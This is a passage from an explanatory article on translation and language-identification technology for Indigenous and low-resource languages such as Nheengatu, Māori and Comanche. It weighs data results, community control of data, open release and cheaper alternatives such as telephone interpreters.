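| No added data | 24.1 | 29.9 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| Further training | 28.9 | 29.0 | 47.5 | 42.7 |
| Similar examples in the prompt | 26.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 54.0 |

For the five easier languages, the same data lowered the score for translation into English by nearly six points in one case and raised it by more than five in the other. A disappointing result may therefore reflect how developers used the data.

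Carraro and colleagues added 3,408 Nheengatu sentence pairs to about 9,600 existing ones. About a third were transcribed conversation, and the rest came mainly from dictionaries and school books.

| chrF++ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, into Nheengatu | 23.1 | 46.8 |
| Conversation, into Portuguese | 22.8 | 49.8 |
| Constitution, into Nheengatu | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| Dictionary-style sentences, into Nheengatu | 60.7 | 60.0 |

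The conversation scores doubled, although none of the test speakers appeared in the training data, and the scores for written text did not change. Testing only on written text would have made the new data look useless. The researchers did not train on the conversations separately, so the other additions may have contributed to the gain.

More text of the same kind would probably not help much in translating the constitution. Many errors involved legal terms such as "death certificate", and the largest modern dictionary had a usable equivalent for only one of the 54 terms still missing. Speakers would first have to agree on words for the others. Computing power was a minor obstacle, since training the smaller model took about 1.3 hours on one graphics processor.

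### Do speakers benefit?

A higher score does not show that speakers will use a system. IBM researchers earlier built Nheengatu translators and asked people to evaluate them, and automatic scores differed substantially from how useful people found the output. IBM did not publish its data or models. Carraro and colleagues published their models and have prepared a 75-item questionnaire, but they have not yet had speakers rate the translations. They recommend the system only as help with reading and writing, not for official translation.

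Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist who has worked with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, questions whether speakers need such systems at all. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), Bird argues that researchers treat Indigenous languages as data to capture, often without asking what the community wants. In a 2022 paper, Bird distinguishes local languages, which people mostly speak among themselves, from the contact languages they use with outsiders. If they already share a contact language, a system that translates the local one mainly helps outsiders to read or address them. Calling the local language "low-resource" then means judging it by a purpose its speakers may not have for it.

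This criticism fits Louisiana Creole fairly well, because its speakers generally know English too. It does not fit the Mam-speaking teenager who unknowingly agreed to his own deportation, because he and the officials shared no contact language. Nheengatu is hard to place because it was the contact language of the Amazon for about two centuries, until Portugal banned it in the 1750s, but is now mainly a local language again. Bird's distinction is most useful before collecting data, as a reason to ask which conversation the system would make possible and who wants to have it.

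### The case for community control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own technology and kept control of the data. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori sentences aloud and gathered about 300 hours of recordings in ten days, enough to train a speech recogniser. It later turned down an American company that wanted to buy Māori speech data.

Te Hiku keeps the recordings under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the data for the people who gave it and does not claim to own it. Outsiders need permission to use the data, and their projects have to benefit Māori.

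A licence of this kind protects only the recordings that the community holds. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on audio from the web. It listed more than a thousand hours of that audio as Māori, and Te Hiku's staff objected. The true amount may be much smaller, because when OpenAI inspected its Welsh data, it found that most was English audio that its language detector had mislabelled.

Community control also requires someone who can speak for the community, and many languages have no organisation like Te Hiku. Carraro and colleagues wrote to the Nheengatu Language Academy, founded in 2021, and received no reply. They say silence is not consent and call their spellings and word list provisional, but they still published their models. Alvarez and colleagues call the Comanche Nation the rightful steward of its language. They put their 412 phrases online after interviewing one community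 member, who had not learned Comanche from his family. The phrases came from public sources, so publishing them may have been legal, but one interview is weak evidence of what the Comanche Nation wants.

### The case for open release

People can use open data to build things that its collector never planned or would not pay for. Meta trained Omnilingual MT on GATITOS, SMOL, the AmericasNLP data, and small collections for Ligurian and Zarma. *WaxalNet* needed no new recording campaign. Outsiders can also find errors in open data, as Kreutzer and colleagues did in their audit, but nobody outside IBM can check its Nheengatu collection.

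People who contribute data usually have no say in how it is used afterwards. Common Voice has traditionally put its recordings in the public domain, so a company may use a volunteer's voice in a product it sells to the volunteer's community.

Carraro and colleagues take an approach between the two extremes, giving each part of their collection its own terms. The constitution is free of copyright under Brazilian law, the conversations are for non-commercial use, and the dictionary's author gave written permission. When a source's owners have not yet agreed, the team publishes the program that extracts the text but not the text itself. Such terms make the data more complicated to use, but they leave more decisions with the people it came from.

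### Communities that want to be included

Many speakers want their language in mainstream products. Google surveyed and talked with native speakers of every SMOL language and reports that it found only enthusiasm, though it acknowledges that some people may prefer their language to stay out. Because Google ran the survey, people who distrust the company may have been less likely to take part. There is also evidence from outside the survey. Members of NKo USA, an organisation that promotes the N'Ko script for the Manding languages of West Africa, co-wrote the SMOL paper and had already built their own translation data. The Nawat speakers who spent years earning a Wikipedia edition also wanted a public presence for their language.

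Supporting a language in detection and translation tools also makes it easier for the authorities to read. Quechua speakers who write in Quechua to avoid moderators could lose that protection, and officials who check refugees' social media accounts could read more of the posts. A community cannot take a dataset back once others have copied it, so people who are unsure about sharing their data have good reason to wait.

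Withholding data hinders machine translation more than it hinders detection. GPT-4o usually needed only one example phrase to tell Comanche from English, and anyone can find a phrase in a printed grammar. Good translation needs thousands of sentences, which a community can more realistically withhold. A community could also agree to detection, so that platforms stop labelling its posts as another language, but refuse to supply text for translation. Even detection alone would make speakers easier to find.

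### Cheaper measures

Some improvements need little or no new data from speakers. The table compares four of them.

| | What it requires | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A "my language is not listed" option | A change to a menu | The user gets no translation |
| A small detector for one region | A few samples per language and a short list of likely languages | The text still needs a translator |
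| An interpreter by telephone | A fee for each call, and knowing which language to ask for | Interpreters for some languages are scarce |
| Published quality for each language | Speakers' ratings, under $1,900 per language pair at Li and colleagues' rates | Bad translations stay bad |

The menu option is probably the best value because it costs so little. But a company would have to store users' answers carefully, since a list of people who speak a persecuted minority's language could put them in danger.

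Regional detectors are less certain to help. *CommonLID* compared AfroLID, built in 2022 for about 500 African languages, with the larger GlotLID and FUN-LangID on the African languages that all three cover. AfroLID scored an F1 of 71.8 and GlotLID scored 88.7, and AfroLID's false positive rate was 35 times GlotLID's. Focusing on one region did not make up for a weaker detector, and AfroLID still had to choose among about 500 languages. The small classifier that separated Yiddish from Hebrew so well had to choose between only two. A regional detector is most likely to work if local knowledge reduces the list to a handful of languages.

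Interpreters are the only one of the four options that can give a person a translation the same day. Whether they are a better use of money than data depends largely on how many people speak the language. If telephone interpreting cost $1 a minute, the $120,000 that African Next Voices spent per language would buy 120,000 minutes. For a language with 8,000 speakers, that is 15 minutes each, enough for a medical appointment or a legal question. For a language with five million speakers, it is less than two seconds each. Recordings can serve any number of people for years, although they are only a first step towards translation. A language with many speakers therefore gains more from data. For a very small one, paying interpreters may help more people sooner, if there are enough interpreters to hire.
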